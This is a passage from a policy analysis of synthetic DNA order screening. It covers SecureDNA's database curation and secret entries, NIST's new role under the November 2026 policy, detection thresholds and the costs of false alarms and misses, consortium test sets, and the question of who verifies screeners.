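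Curation greatly reduces the number of sequences flagged. The project tested more than 150,000 customer sequences against a version of the database that still contained the entries removed by curators, and about 4% had at least one match. About two-thirds of those, nearly 4,000 sequences or 2.6% of the total, matched only removed entries, so the working system would not have flagged them. False alarms would probably be most common in the first days of an outbreak, when laboratories urgently need DNA to develop tests and vaccines.

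Each entry also has regional tags, which let the system follow the law where the supplier operates. Staff get another set of alerts when a government regulates a new agent, and they update the tags on its entries. If later research shows that an unregulated agent is not a credible threat, staff can remove it from the database.

Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware for the keyservers and database would be enough to screen the whole world's orders for five years, so most of the continuing expense is likely to be skilled staff. The project took no government money so that it could stay internationally neutral. It relied on philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving and an anonymous donor in mainland China.

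### One researcher and one curator

SecureDNA's designers propose letting scientists report threats privately, so that only the reporting scientist and one approved curator would know what each threat was. They would do this only after outside teams had thoroughly tested the system's security. At the time of the 2024 paper, every entry in the database was still a publicly known hazard.

If a scientist realises that an obscure virus could cause a pandemic, publishing a warning would also inform attackers, but staying silent would leave suppliers unprotected. Under the proposal, a confidential database entry would protect suppliers without announcing the threat.

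But if a lone curator accepts a mistaken report, no colleague can catch the error. If the curator leaves or dies, the scrambled entry will remain in the database, but there may be nobody left to judge whether it should. Customers receive information about a match when their order matches a public hazard, but the system could hardly explain a match to a secret one. Baum and colleagues write that, by design, "no one" should know the full list in readable form. This makes a leak much less harmful, but also means that nobody can review the whole list.

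A second curator would solve some of these problems, but one more person would then know the secret. That seems acceptable for an entry that can block research anywhere in the world.

### NIST's new duty

NIST now has to keep a list that federally funded laboratories effectively cannot avoid. The agency has clearer authority than any private list-keeper, and it answers to Congress and the courts.

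Its funding is much less clear. 王 reports that the government gave NIST the job of implementing the policy without enough money to do it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time with uncertain funding. The industry consortium's database shows that a list needs people to maintain it long after its launch. If the money runs out, NIST's list could go out of date while remaining compulsory.

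NTI's summary of the policy does not mention who may read the list, who may propose an entry or how quickly NIST must act on a new threat. NIST's earlier work leaves open whether the list will be public. NIST has published a test data set for screeners, including its own label for each sequence. It has also worked with EBRC on how to structure a database of sequences of concern, and the project summary in EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* asks participants to consider "security and access controls", which would be unnecessary if anyone could download the database.

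NIST could build on the monthly screening tests it has worked on since August 2025 with IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It could combine their database entries, but it would then have to reconcile a public list with one that almost nobody is allowed to read.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for secrecy is that publishing true information can lead to harm, a risk known as an information hazard. How much harm a list could do depends on what is in it. The names of regulated pathogens are already public, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from a list of them. A list of the particular genes that make those pathogens dangerous would save the attacker some time searching the literature. A list of unregulated threats, or of altered sequences that experts expect to work, could give the attacker new ideas.

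So the more expert work goes into a list, the more dangerous it is to publish. This is a problem for the functional definition of danger, which requires that work. If NIST adds harmful genes from unregulated organisms, it will have a stronger reason to restrict access, but its decisions will also be more open to dispute.

Wheeler and colleagues argue for openness by analogy with computer security, where outside experts find faults in open-source software and help to fix them. They admit that an attacker could study an open screener to evade it, but think the gains from wider use and outside testing outweigh that risk. The argument is convincing for the Common Mechanism's initial list, which contains only public information about regulated agents. It is weaker for new threats, because nobody can make a published virus harmless again in the way that a programmer can repair a published software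 flaw.

Secrecy also has risks, because outsiders can't check the list. If a list-keeper leaves out a serious threat, no outside scientist will notice. If it lists a harmless gene, laboratories that use the gene will face delays without knowing that others have the same problem. Its choices may also be biased, for instance if curators who mostly read research from rich countries are slow to list a crop disease that threatens farmers elsewhere.

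A dishonest list-keeper could add a competitor's gene to hold up the competitor's orders. Because verified screeners report flagged orders, federal authorities will also hear about people who order a sequence on NIST's list. An official who wanted to watch a particular line of research could add the relevant genes and describe them as secret threats. There is no evidence that any DNA list-keeper has done either of these things, but if the list were secret, outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

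Some uncertainty can help security even if the reference list has no hidden entries. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for the non-profit Sentinel Bio, including "strategic ambiguity", which means that an attacker should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A government could publish the rules and the baseline list but keep each supplier's test results confidential, so that attackers would not know which suppliers screen poorly.

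### The 2025 protein study and its restricted data

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of AI-redesigned proteins, led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, that put one middle course into practice. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they did not show that the new versions would be harmful.

The researchers told screening companies about the problem in confidence before publishing it, as security researchers do with software flaws. This gave the companies time to write the fixes that the Hindustan Times reported. On average, the updated tools caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that the researchers considered most likely to still work. Employees of several screening organisations were among the researchers, which helps explain why the fixes came so quickly.

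The paper does not include all of its data and code. Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, institution and reasons, and a committee of experts reviews the request. The material is sorted into tiers by how much harm it could do, and successful applicants sign an agreement on its use. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer hazardous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

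That is more careful than withholding the data, because independent scientists can still check the results. But IBBIS maintains the Common Mechanism, one of the tools that the study tested, a member of its staff co-wrote the study, and it controls access to the evidence. A scientist who suspected that the study overstated the Common Mechanism's performance would have to apply to IBBIS for the data. The expert committee reduces this conflict of interest, provided its members are independent enough to approve a critic's application.

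Wheeler and colleagues had suggested a similar division for the Common Mechanism. The baseline database would stay public, while databases with more novel sequences might go only to approved users, such as suppliers and screener developers. Because suppliers and developers have commercial interests in the list, approved users should also include some people who have none, such as academic virologists and biosafety officers.

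### Cleared reviewers and logs of changes

Tiered access lets people consult a list for their own work. A review panel would instead look for mistakes and abuse. Its members would pass security checks, read the whole list or a random sample, and publish general findings. For example, they could report that they had examined 500 entries and found adequate evidence for 480, without naming any.

Each reviewer adds some risk of a leak. If every member of a panel of five independently had a 1% chance of disclosing the list, the chance of at least one disclosure would be $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. That may be too high for a list of unpublished pandemic threats but acceptable for a list of genes already described in journals. Reviewers can also each examine a different part of the list, so that none of them sees all of it.

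The list-keeper can log changes to the list without showing the entries to more people. For each addition or removal, it records the date, the type of entry and the reason in general terms. It can also publish a hash of each version, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the list. Mixing in a secret random value before hashing prevents outsiders from testing guesses about what the list contains. If an epidemic later broke out, investigators could obtain the old version, recompute the hash to confirm that the list was unaltered, and check whether the virus was on it when a supplier accepted the order. SecureDNA's receipts already record the database version for each order, so investigators would know which version to examine.

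A log would stop the keeper from quietly rewriting the list after something goes wrong. But it cannot show that an entry is correct, and a dishonest keeper could record a false reason.

### Apple's two-list rule

Reviews and logs expose abuse after it has happened, while a rule Apple designed in 2021 was meant to prevent any list-keeper from adding an entry on its own.

That August, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photographs users uploaded to its iCloud storage service. The iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photograph and compare it with a scrambled list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing from a single match. After about 30 matches, its staff could examine the matching images and, if they confirmed that the images showed abuse, would report the account to the American clearing house for such material.

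Users could not inspect the list, because the images behind it are illegal to possess. Critics therefore asked what would stop a government from adding a political cartoon or a photograph of a protest. Apple answered that the list sent to phones would include a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations, in jurisdictions under different governments, had each supplied it independently. Apple also promised to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so that users could confirm they had the same version as everyone else, and to let outside auditors check that it had combined the sources correctly.

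Many security researchers and civil-liberties groups thought this insufficient. Two governments could cooperate and press their organisations to submit the same image. More fundamentally, the rule was Apple's own policy, and Apple could change it, or a government with power over its business could force it to. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but users could rely only on that promise. An auditor could confirm that two organisations had supplied an entry, but that would not show what the original image was.

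Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer who helped conceive SecureDNA, and thirteen other researchers argued in October 2021 that scanning on people's devices created serious risks even if its designers meant well. Apple had postponed its plan for such scanning that September, and it abandoned the plan in December 2022. The company later acknowledged that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to wider surveillance.

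Some of these objections carry less weight for DNA screening. A supplier screens an order that a customer has chosen to send it, which is much less intrusive than searching a person's photographs. But the objection about who controls the rule applies in full. NIST could promise to add only entries that two independent bodies support, but a later administration could drop the promise.

The two-list rule also leaves more dangerous items off the list, which is a bigger problem for DNA. Suppose each of two list-keepers independently lists 1% of harmless items by mistake and overlooks 10% of dangerous ones. If an item is listed only when both include it, the share of harmless items listed falls to $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in ten thousand, but the share of dangerous items missed rises to $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. Apple could tolerate many missing images because it would act only on accounts with dozens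 of matches, whereas one missing pandemic virus could be catastrophic.

A better rule for DNA screening would let either list-keeper add a temporary entry at once and require both to agree before it became permanent. SecureDNA's uncurated entries already provide the first step. Joint approval would need independent list-keepers, and the field is small. The Common Mechanism and SecureDNA both received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Giving, and both start from official control lists. Monrad and colleagues announced in November 2026 that Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building the Common Mechanism, was taking charge of Sentinel Bio's DNA security programme. Shared funders and staff are not evidence of wrongdoing, but list-keepers that rely on the same sources and few experts will tend to overlook the same threats.

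## Who sets the detection threshold, and who pays for its errors?

Someone has to choose a detection threshold, which determines how closely a DNA order must resemble an entry on the reference list before the screener flags it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous orders but also delays more harmless ones. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but whoever sets the threshold must still make a value judgement about how many needless delays are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

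### Why most flags are false alarms

The sensitivity of a screener, $s$, is the share of dangerous orders that it flags. Its false positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless orders that it flags. The base rate, $p$, is the share of all orders that are dangerous. A fraction $sp$ of all orders are therefore both dangerous and flagged, and a fraction $f(1-p)$ are harmless but flagged anyway. The share of flags that are real is

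$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

In an invented example, suppliers receive one million orders, ten of them dangerous, and use a screener with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 9.9 of the dangerous orders and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand is for a dangerous order, so an employee who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 99.9% of the time.

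Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch one extra dangerous order in every ten million. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false flags, but roughly 99 of every 100 remaining flags would still be false, mainly because dangerous orders are so rare.

Nobody knows the real base rate of dangerous orders. In the example, danger is defined by actual risk rather than by the specification, so an order counts as dangerous only if the customer would use it to do harm.

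### How the cost of a miss sets the threshold

Let $q$ be the probability that a particular order is dangerous, given what the screener can tell about it. Let $C_{fp}$ be the cost of a needless flag and $C_{fn}$ the cost of a miss. A flag is wasted only if the order is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-q)C_{fp}$. Shipping does damage only if the order is dangerous, so the expected cost of shipping is $qC_{fn}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when $qC_{fn}$ is greater than $(1-q)C_{fp}$, which rearranges to

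$$q > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

People who agree on the odds that an order is dangerous can still set different thresholds if they disagree about whose losses count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supplier's manager and a public health official agree that an order has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and that a needless flag costs 500 dollars. The manager counts what a miss would cost the company in fines and lost business, on average 200,000 dollars. That gives a threshold of 500/200,500, or about one in 400, so the company ships the order. The official counts the expected harm to everybody, 50 million dollars, which gives a threshold of about one in 100,000, and would flag the same order.

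The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. Anyone who flags orders at a probability of one in 1,000 is treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a needless flag, whether or not they have thought about it that way. Someone who regarded a pandemic as infinitely bad would have to flag every order, including those with no match. Nobody does this, so everyone who runs a screener has accepted some finite ratio.

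The rule oversimplifies by treating false positives and misses as independent. Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024) warn in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* that too many false positives cause decision fatigue, which can lead staff to clear a dangerous sequence by accident. Lowering the threshold too far may therefore increase misses.

### From 200 letters to 50

Screeners measure the length and closeness of a match as proxies for the probability $q$. The official texts have mostly set limits on length.

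| Text | Who chose the number | Length in letters | What the number limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 draft guidance | HHS | 200 | The shortest order covered |
| 2010 guidance | HHS | 200 | The shortest dangerous stretch a supplier must be able to detect |
| 2023 guidance | HHS | 200, falling to 50 within three years | The shortest stretch to screen |
| 2024 framework | OSTP | 200, falling to 50 on 13 October 2026 | The shortest stretch to screen |
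| November 2026 policy | White House | 50 | The shortest order that suppliers must screen |
| SecureDNA | Its designers | 30 | The shortest order and the shortest DNA match |

HHS had little scientific basis for originally setting the minimum order length for screening at 200 letters of DNA. According to Epstein and colleagues, some people who commented on the draft thought the limit was too short and others called it arbitrary. At a meeting held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science in January 2010, participants suggested having no cut-off for double-stranded DNA. HHS agreed that the number was arbitrary and advised suppliers to screen every double-stranded order, but it kept 200 letters as the length of dangerous sequence that suppliers had to be able to detect inside a longer order. The figure then stayed in federal guidance for more than a decade.

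HHS left single-stranded DNA out of the 2010 guidance. It reasoned that single strands, which are usually much shorter, were harder to turn into a dangerous agent, and that screening would be much harder for their makers than for gene suppliers. The 2023 guidance covered single-stranded DNA.

The move to 50 began with the public comments that HHS requested in 2020. Epstein and colleagues found that commenters broadly agreed the window should shrink to 40 or 50 letters, and HHS chose 50. Suppliers' practice varied considerably at around that time. *Screening State of Play*, a survey of suppliers, covered seven organisations that made single strands, of which three did not screen them at all and one screened them down to 30 letters.

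Experts consulted for *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* have since supported the threshold of 50 as a balance between what is technically feasible and what suppliers can put into practice. They thought building anything substantial from much shorter pieces was possible but very difficult. Screening software is also more accurate on longer sequences.

In 王's report, Esvelt objects that the November policy leaves orders below 50 unscreened, which he thinks someone planning an attack could exploit. The two sides may be thinking of different attackers. Technical difficulty protects well against amateurs but poorly against skilled teams, so a rule-maker who worries mainly about skilled teams has reason to set a lower limit. Esvelt also helped develop a system that already screens at 30, so a lower limit would cost his project little, while other screeners might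 need expensive changes.

SecureDNA can use such short windows because it looks for exact matches. There are $4^{30}$ possible sequences of 30 letters, about a billion billion, so a random sequence will almost never match a database entry by chance. The curators also remove stretches that occur in harmless genes. Short sequences are harder to screen with a method that accepts loose resemblance, because 30 letters provide very little information to compare.

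NTI describes the 50 nucleotides in the November policy as a minimum order length, but doesn't specify the shortest match within a longer order that must be flagged. If the policy doesn't either, NIST will set that minimum when it writes the algorithm, and the public debate over 50 will have covered only the length of orders.

### The similarity cut-off

A screener that accepts imperfect matches also needs a rule for how imperfect they may be. HHS avoided setting one in 2010. Some commenters wanted suppliers to identify every organism whose DNA was similar to the order above a fixed cut-off, but HHS kept to the single closest match. It said a fixed cut-off would need much more work from human experts, and that nobody yet had a non-arbitrary way to decide when those experts should step in. The 2023 guidance did not specify a similarity level either.

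This omission matters more than the length. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) ran 141,651 publicly available synthetic sequences through UltraSEQ, a screener made by the research organisation Battelle, and changed its settings one at a time. UltraSEQ scores a match by multiplying the percentage of the sequence that is identical by the percentage of the region that the match covers. A match that is 60% identical and covers half the region, for example, scores 0.3.

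| Minimum length | Minimum score | Sequences flagged | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 11,181 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 13,435 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.1 | about 19,700 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 0.5 | about 6,400 | 4.5% |

Reducing the minimum length from 200 letters to 50 increased the number of flags by about a fifth. Some of the added flags were useful, such as one for a 314-letter sequence containing a 144-letter stretch that resembled part of a toxin gene. The screener had not flagged that stretch at the 200-letter setting. Changing the minimum similarity score had a larger effect: raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 removed more than half of all flags. For years the government consulted the public about the length, while each company chose its own minimum similarity score.

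Battelle's reasons for choosing 0.2 show how a value judgement gets into a technical setting. Gemler and colleagues started from earlier research on groups of proteins that share at least 45% of their sequence over 64% of their length, which gives a score of 0.288. Proteins in the same group nearly always had the same function. The team then "conservatively" rounded 0.288 down to 0.2. The research supports a figure near 0.29. Going lower reflects a view that it is better to flag too much than too little, and a company with thinner margins could have rounded up to 0.3 on the same evidence.

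The definition of a sequence of concern had an even larger effect. When the team added harmful genes from unregulated organisms, as HHS wanted suppliers to do eventually, the screener flagged 11,009 sequences in addition to the 2,426 it had already flagged. Gemler and colleagues call this a paradox in the incentives for screening, because a company that improves its database of dangerous genes gives its own staff more flags to review.

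These figures come from one screener, and the researchers worked for Battelle and for Twist, a DNA supplier. The sequences came from a public database, not from customers, although the researchers say the pattern resembled real orders that Battelle had screened. The data set contained nothing shorter than 50 letters, so the results are little help in predicting what would happen if suppliers had to screen shorter orders.

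SecureDNA flagged far fewer sequences when Baum and colleagues screened real orders. About 0.9% raised a flag, and about 0.4% would have been denied. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial. The gap between the two studies shows that serious screening systems can differ widely in which sequences they flag for a person's attention. It does not show that SecureDNA is ten times as accurate, because the studies used different sequences and different definitions of danger.

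### What four screeners agreed on

To measure a screener's sensitivity and false positive rate, a tester needs sequences with agreed classifications. Between March and September 2023, a working group of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium built a prototype set. Four screener developers (Aclid, Battelle, NTI and Raytheon BBN) and two suppliers (Twist and IDT) took part. The group chose three groups of regulated organisms: the orbiviruses, which cause bluetongue and African horse sickness in livestock; *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia; and *Coccidioides*, the fungus that causes valley fever.

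Each developer ran its own screener on the sequences, and the group sorted the results into four classes.

- "Flag" meant that at least one screener flagged the sequence and none cleared it.
- "No flag" meant that at least two screeners cleared it and none flagged it.
- "Optional flag" meant that no screener did either, but the sequence was unique to a regulated pathogen.
- "Undetermined" meant that some screeners flagged it, others cleared it, and discussion did not settle the matter.

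The screeners agreed completely on the orbiviruses and flagged 99.87% of the sequences. The exceptions were mislabelled or did not correspond to real viral sequences. Wheeler and colleagues report consistent results for 88.9% of the *Francisella* sequences and 98.4% of the *Coccidioides* sequences.

Those two percentages overstate how often the group reached a definite answer, because they count "optional flag" as agreement even though it meant the screeners didn't know what to do with the sequence. Optional flags made up more than a third of the consistent results for *Francisella* and nearly five-sixths of those for *Coccidioides*. Without them, the group had a definite, uncontested answer for fewer than 60% of the bacterial sequences and about one in six of the fungal ones.

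The 125 undetermined *Francisella* sequences fell into 18 clusters. In two clusters, scientists had not settled whether the gene matters for disease, and three others contained poorly labelled material. The other thirteen contained genes that many organisms share. The group thought these genes carried minimal risk but could not tell whether export law covered them. More laboratory work would not resolve most cases, because the uncertainty is about what the regulations mean. The group therefore planned to ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, for a ruling.

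Wheeler and colleagues trace many of the differences to the developers' starting assumptions. Some screeners treated a sequence that resembled a regulated one as dangerous until shown to be harmless, and others did the reverse. Choosing a default in this way also means weighing missed threats against false alarms, but without putting a number on the ratio. The developers were partly responding to their customers, because some suppliers wanted as few flags as possible while others were willing to pay for more investigation.

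The prototype was a sensible start but an easy test. The working group picked organisms whose classification was relatively clear. Every sequence had at least 200 letters, so the exercise could not show how the screeners would handle a limit of 50. Without ordinary customer orders, it also could not measure the false positive rate a supplier would see in daily business. The agreed answers came largely from the screeners under test, so a mistake shared by all four would have entered the answer key. The group recommended a full version with 156 sets, covering all 39 clusters in the consortium's database and their unregulated relatives.

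*A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening* reports that NIST published a comparison of several screeners on a standard test set in 2025. NIST's labels will matter more now that suppliers need a screener that NIST has verified. If NIST labels one of the thirteen shared genes as dangerous, a developer that considers it harmless may have to flag it anyway to pass.

### Who pays for each error

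Suppliers pay first for a needless flag, and staff cost them much more than software. Baum and colleagues estimate that a very large supplier could run its side of SecureDNA on three desktop computers costing $2,000 each. Wheeler and colleagues say that investigating a single sequence by hand can take several hours and requires knowledge of microbiology, biochemistry and toxicology. If each of the 10,000 flags in the invented example took three hours, the work would occupy about 17 people full time for a year. This is closer to an upper estimate, because staff can clear many flags faster, but it explains why companies care so much about false positives.

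The industry argued over this cost as early as 2009. Epstein and colleagues write that a German trade association had drafted a code under which human experts would examine possible matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Its proponents withdrew it within months, after critics said it would be less effective than what many firms already did. DNA has since become much cheaper, so suppliers earn less on each order to pay for an expert's time. The burden is heaviest for companies that sell large numbers of short, cheap sequences.

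A miss can also harm the supplier. If it ships a controlled sequence without the necessary licence, it may face severe fines and damage to its reputation. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and an epidemic could do far greater harm to the public. A supplier that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to choose a higher threshold than the public would want, even if its managers are conscientious. This is a strong argument against letting companies set the threshold.

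Customers wait while the supplier investigates, some much longer than others. A well-known university can quickly name a biosafety officer and provide a list of publications, but a new company, or a college with little research money, may have neither. HHS recognised the problem in 2010, when it added an option for customers without an affiliation or publications to supply references. Supplying references is better than being refused automatically, but it still takes time, and a small laboratory may have few contacts whom a foreign supplier would recognise.

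SecureDNA's solution has a similar weakness. A laboratory can obtain an electronic exemption that lets approved researchers order particular hazards without being denied each time. The physical security key costs only $20 to $30, but a biosafety officer must sign the exemption using a certificate from a higher authority, such as a national one. A rich university with an established biosafety office can arrange this once for a whole laboratory. In a country with no such authority, researchers might have to pay a commercial service to vet them. The same screener could therefore hold up a poorer laboratory's order but allow an identical one from a richer laboratory.

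The November policy may widen this difference inside the United States. According to 王, Esvelt expects it to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. A large university can hire another officer, but at a small institution the work may fall to one person with other duties. The average harm from a needless flag would not show this, because a two-week delay may inconvenience one laboratory but end another's short grant.

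The public suffers most of the harm from a miss and has the least say in the threshold. Needless flags also harm the public by slowing research on vaccines and treatments, but that harm is spread thinly and hard to see. Even people who work on this full time find it easier to set a target for misses than for needless flags. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. They also want DNA to remain "low-cost and low-friction" for legitimate customers, but they don't specify how much cost or friction would be too much.

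NIST will now largely make this choice for federally funded research, and neither kind of error will harm it directly. It would take the blame if someone traced an outbreak to an order its algorithm had passed, while few people outside the affected laboratories would notice 10,000 late deliveries. That gives it a reason to set the threshold low, though complaints from suppliers may push the other way. NIST could make the choice easier to judge by publishing how much worse it assumes a missed threat is than a needless flag, along with separate counts of needless flags for large and small institutions. Neither disclosure would reveal which sequences are on the list.

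## Who tests the DNA screeners, and with what authority?

For most of the industry's history, the companies that screened DNA orders also vouched for their own screening. Under the November 2026 policy, NIST will test the screeners, and suppliers that want federally funded customers will have to use a screener that has passed.

### The suppliers' own rules

In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That summer, seven DNA companies formed a consortium to agree on common security practices. According to Epstein and colleagues, the companies wanted to prevent misuse and to influence any regulation. They were already worried about a 2004 act of Congress that made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly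 that it arguably covered the much milder virus used as the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a serious crime.

Five companies launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. An earlier consortium had worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. The IGSC's protocol sets out how members should screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report orders, and comply with the law. When the software finds a possible pathogen or toxin, a human expert accepts the order, asks for further checks on the customer, or rejects it. In 2017 members committed to supplying DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories, and since 2024 the protocol has barred sales of such DNA to resellers that do not identify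 the end users.

The companies published their voluntary protocol almost a year before the government issued its first final guidance, and some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than the companies already met. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that voluntary compliance with the guidance was widespread.

The protocol's main weakness is that members vouch for their own compliance. Gammack calls it "largely an honor system", since companies have agreed on how to behave and asked one another to comply. The consortium's large share of global synthesis also offers limited protection, because an attacker can go to a company outside it. Melissa Hopkins and Ishan Mehta, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

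Monrad and colleagues therefore set a target for companies instead of orders. They want more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% of companies screened, an attacker who tried five at random would have a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of reaching at least one that didn't. But each attempt at a company that screens would risk a report to the authorities, so the attacker might not get as far as the fifth.

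### Promises on a website

The US government also relied on self-attestation in its 2024 framework. Federally funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that declared they met the requirements, either on their websites or when a customer asked. In its three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies acknowledges the purchasing rule, declares that it complies with the framework, and agrees to update the statement if anything changes. The Johns Hopkins center published a *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, which showed buyers which companies had made the declaration, but not how well their screeners worked.

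In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to develop specifications for DNA screening and ways of assessing whether suppliers met them. He told the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests and report each year on how to improve the system. Epstein and colleagues found that neither agency had produced the required work when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By 2026, some suppliers were asking for compulsory rules. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists the signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Gammack says the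 suppliers take this position because one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

### How the November 2026 policy divides the work

The new policy, known as NSTM-6, replaces declarations with tests and divides the work among several parts of the government.

NIST will write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners. According to NTI, NIST will also "red-team" both screeners and suppliers, meaning it will play the attacker to see what gets through. Testing both is sensible because a good screener is little use if the supplier's staff ignore its flags or accept a false identity.

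HHS, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of approved companies, or "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send its orders to a verified screener, check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training organisation, says that providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors can meet the requirements jointly. A small reseller could therefore presumably rely on the manufacturer's screening instead of building its own.

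The rules for benchtop machines are stricter than they were in 2024. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and limited offline use must meet conditions that NIST has verified. The stricter rules matter because commercial suppliers do not see what a laboratory prints for itself.

Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report to the government any concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures for these reports. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers reported suspicious orders themselves, so a careless or dishonest company could suppress a flag by doing nothing. Direct reporting by screeners prevents this. It could also help investigators notice when one person orders related pieces from several companies, which no single supplier can see. But the authorities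 will need biologists to identify the many false alarms.

The agencies that fund research will penalise buyers who break the rules, and the policy threatens loss of funding and eligibility. The most serious threat to a university may come from the False Claims Act, and liability under it would be in addition to those penalties. If a university knowingly makes a false statement about compliance to get paid, the government can sue for three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows of the breach can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Courts ask whether the broken condition mattered to the government's decision to pay, which should be easier to prove here because the policy explicitly links compliance to payment decisions.

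These penalties fall on the buyers, who are the least able to judge a screener. A biologist ordering a gene cannot tell whether the supplier's software works, but can check whether HHS has listed the company, so the public list protects honest buyers as well as controlling them. A supplier's strongest incentive is probably to stay on the list, because its federally funded customers would have to buy elsewhere if it were removed.

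According to 王, the requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, which puts the last of them at about 11 October 2027. Once fully in force, the policy will also replace the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance.

### Should NIST test against its own list?

NIST will keep the list of dangerous sequences, write the standard and test screeners against it. There are good practical reasons to give one agency all three jobs. When four screener developers disagreed in 2023 about whether shared bacterial genes should raise a flag, no one involved had the authority to settle the matter. NIST will have the authority to classify a gene, put the classification in the standard and test for it, so developers will not face one agency that requires a flag and another that penalises it. If a red team finds a way past the screeners, NIST can revise the algorithm without waiting for another department.

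If NIST tests screeners against its own list, the tests will not reveal that a dangerous toxin is missing from it. If someone at NIST later notices the omission, reporting it will mean admitting that the agency verified screeners against a faulty standard.

NIST has faced a version of this problem in cryptography. In 2006 it published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. The following year, two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants in one of its methods could hold a hidden key for predicting the output. In 2013, newspapers reported from leaked documents that the National Security Agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Products that used it had passed NIST's validation programme because they followed the standard correctly. Outsiders were able to find the flaw because the standard was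 public. If NIST keeps part of its DNA list secret, independent biologists will be much less likely to find a similar mistake.

That validation programme does offer a useful precedent for dividing the work. NIST writes the cryptographic standards, private laboratories that it has accredited run the tests, and government staff review the results. A similar arrangement for DNA screeners would let NIST concentrate on the list and standard. But the product's maker chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Accredited laboratories would also test against NIST's standard, so they would be no more likely than NIST to notice a toxin missing from the list.

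Biden's 2023 order separated the roles differently, by giving the stress tests to Homeland Security. The order produced no tests, but that is weak evidence against separating the roles, because the agencies had less than 15 months before the next president cancelled it. The outcome does show that dividing the work leaves more agencies that can fall behind.

NIST can reasonably test whether screeners follow its standard, because it knows the standard best, but someone else should look for dangers that the standard omits. An outside red team could order sequences of its own choosing, including unlisted ones, and report the results to both Congress and NIST. It would need access to sensitive biology, but not necessarily to NIST's full list, because it could learn a good deal from which of its orders went through.

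### How much testing NIST can afford

Doubts about NIST's budget, which Drew Endy and NTI have both raised, matter for the quality of the tests as well as for the upkeep of the list. Suppose a screener misses a fraction $m$ of dangerous sequences, and NIST sends it $n$ of them. The chance that it catches them all is

$$(1-m)^n$$

A screener that misses 1% of dangerous sequences would catch all 300 in a test only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 300 is fairly good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. Showing to the same standard that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sequences. These figures hold only if the test sequences are a fair sample of what an attacker would order, and a competent attacker would look for sequences that the screener is likely to miss. Testing for those requires skilled people to keep designing new ways to disguise dangerous sequences as the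 software changes.

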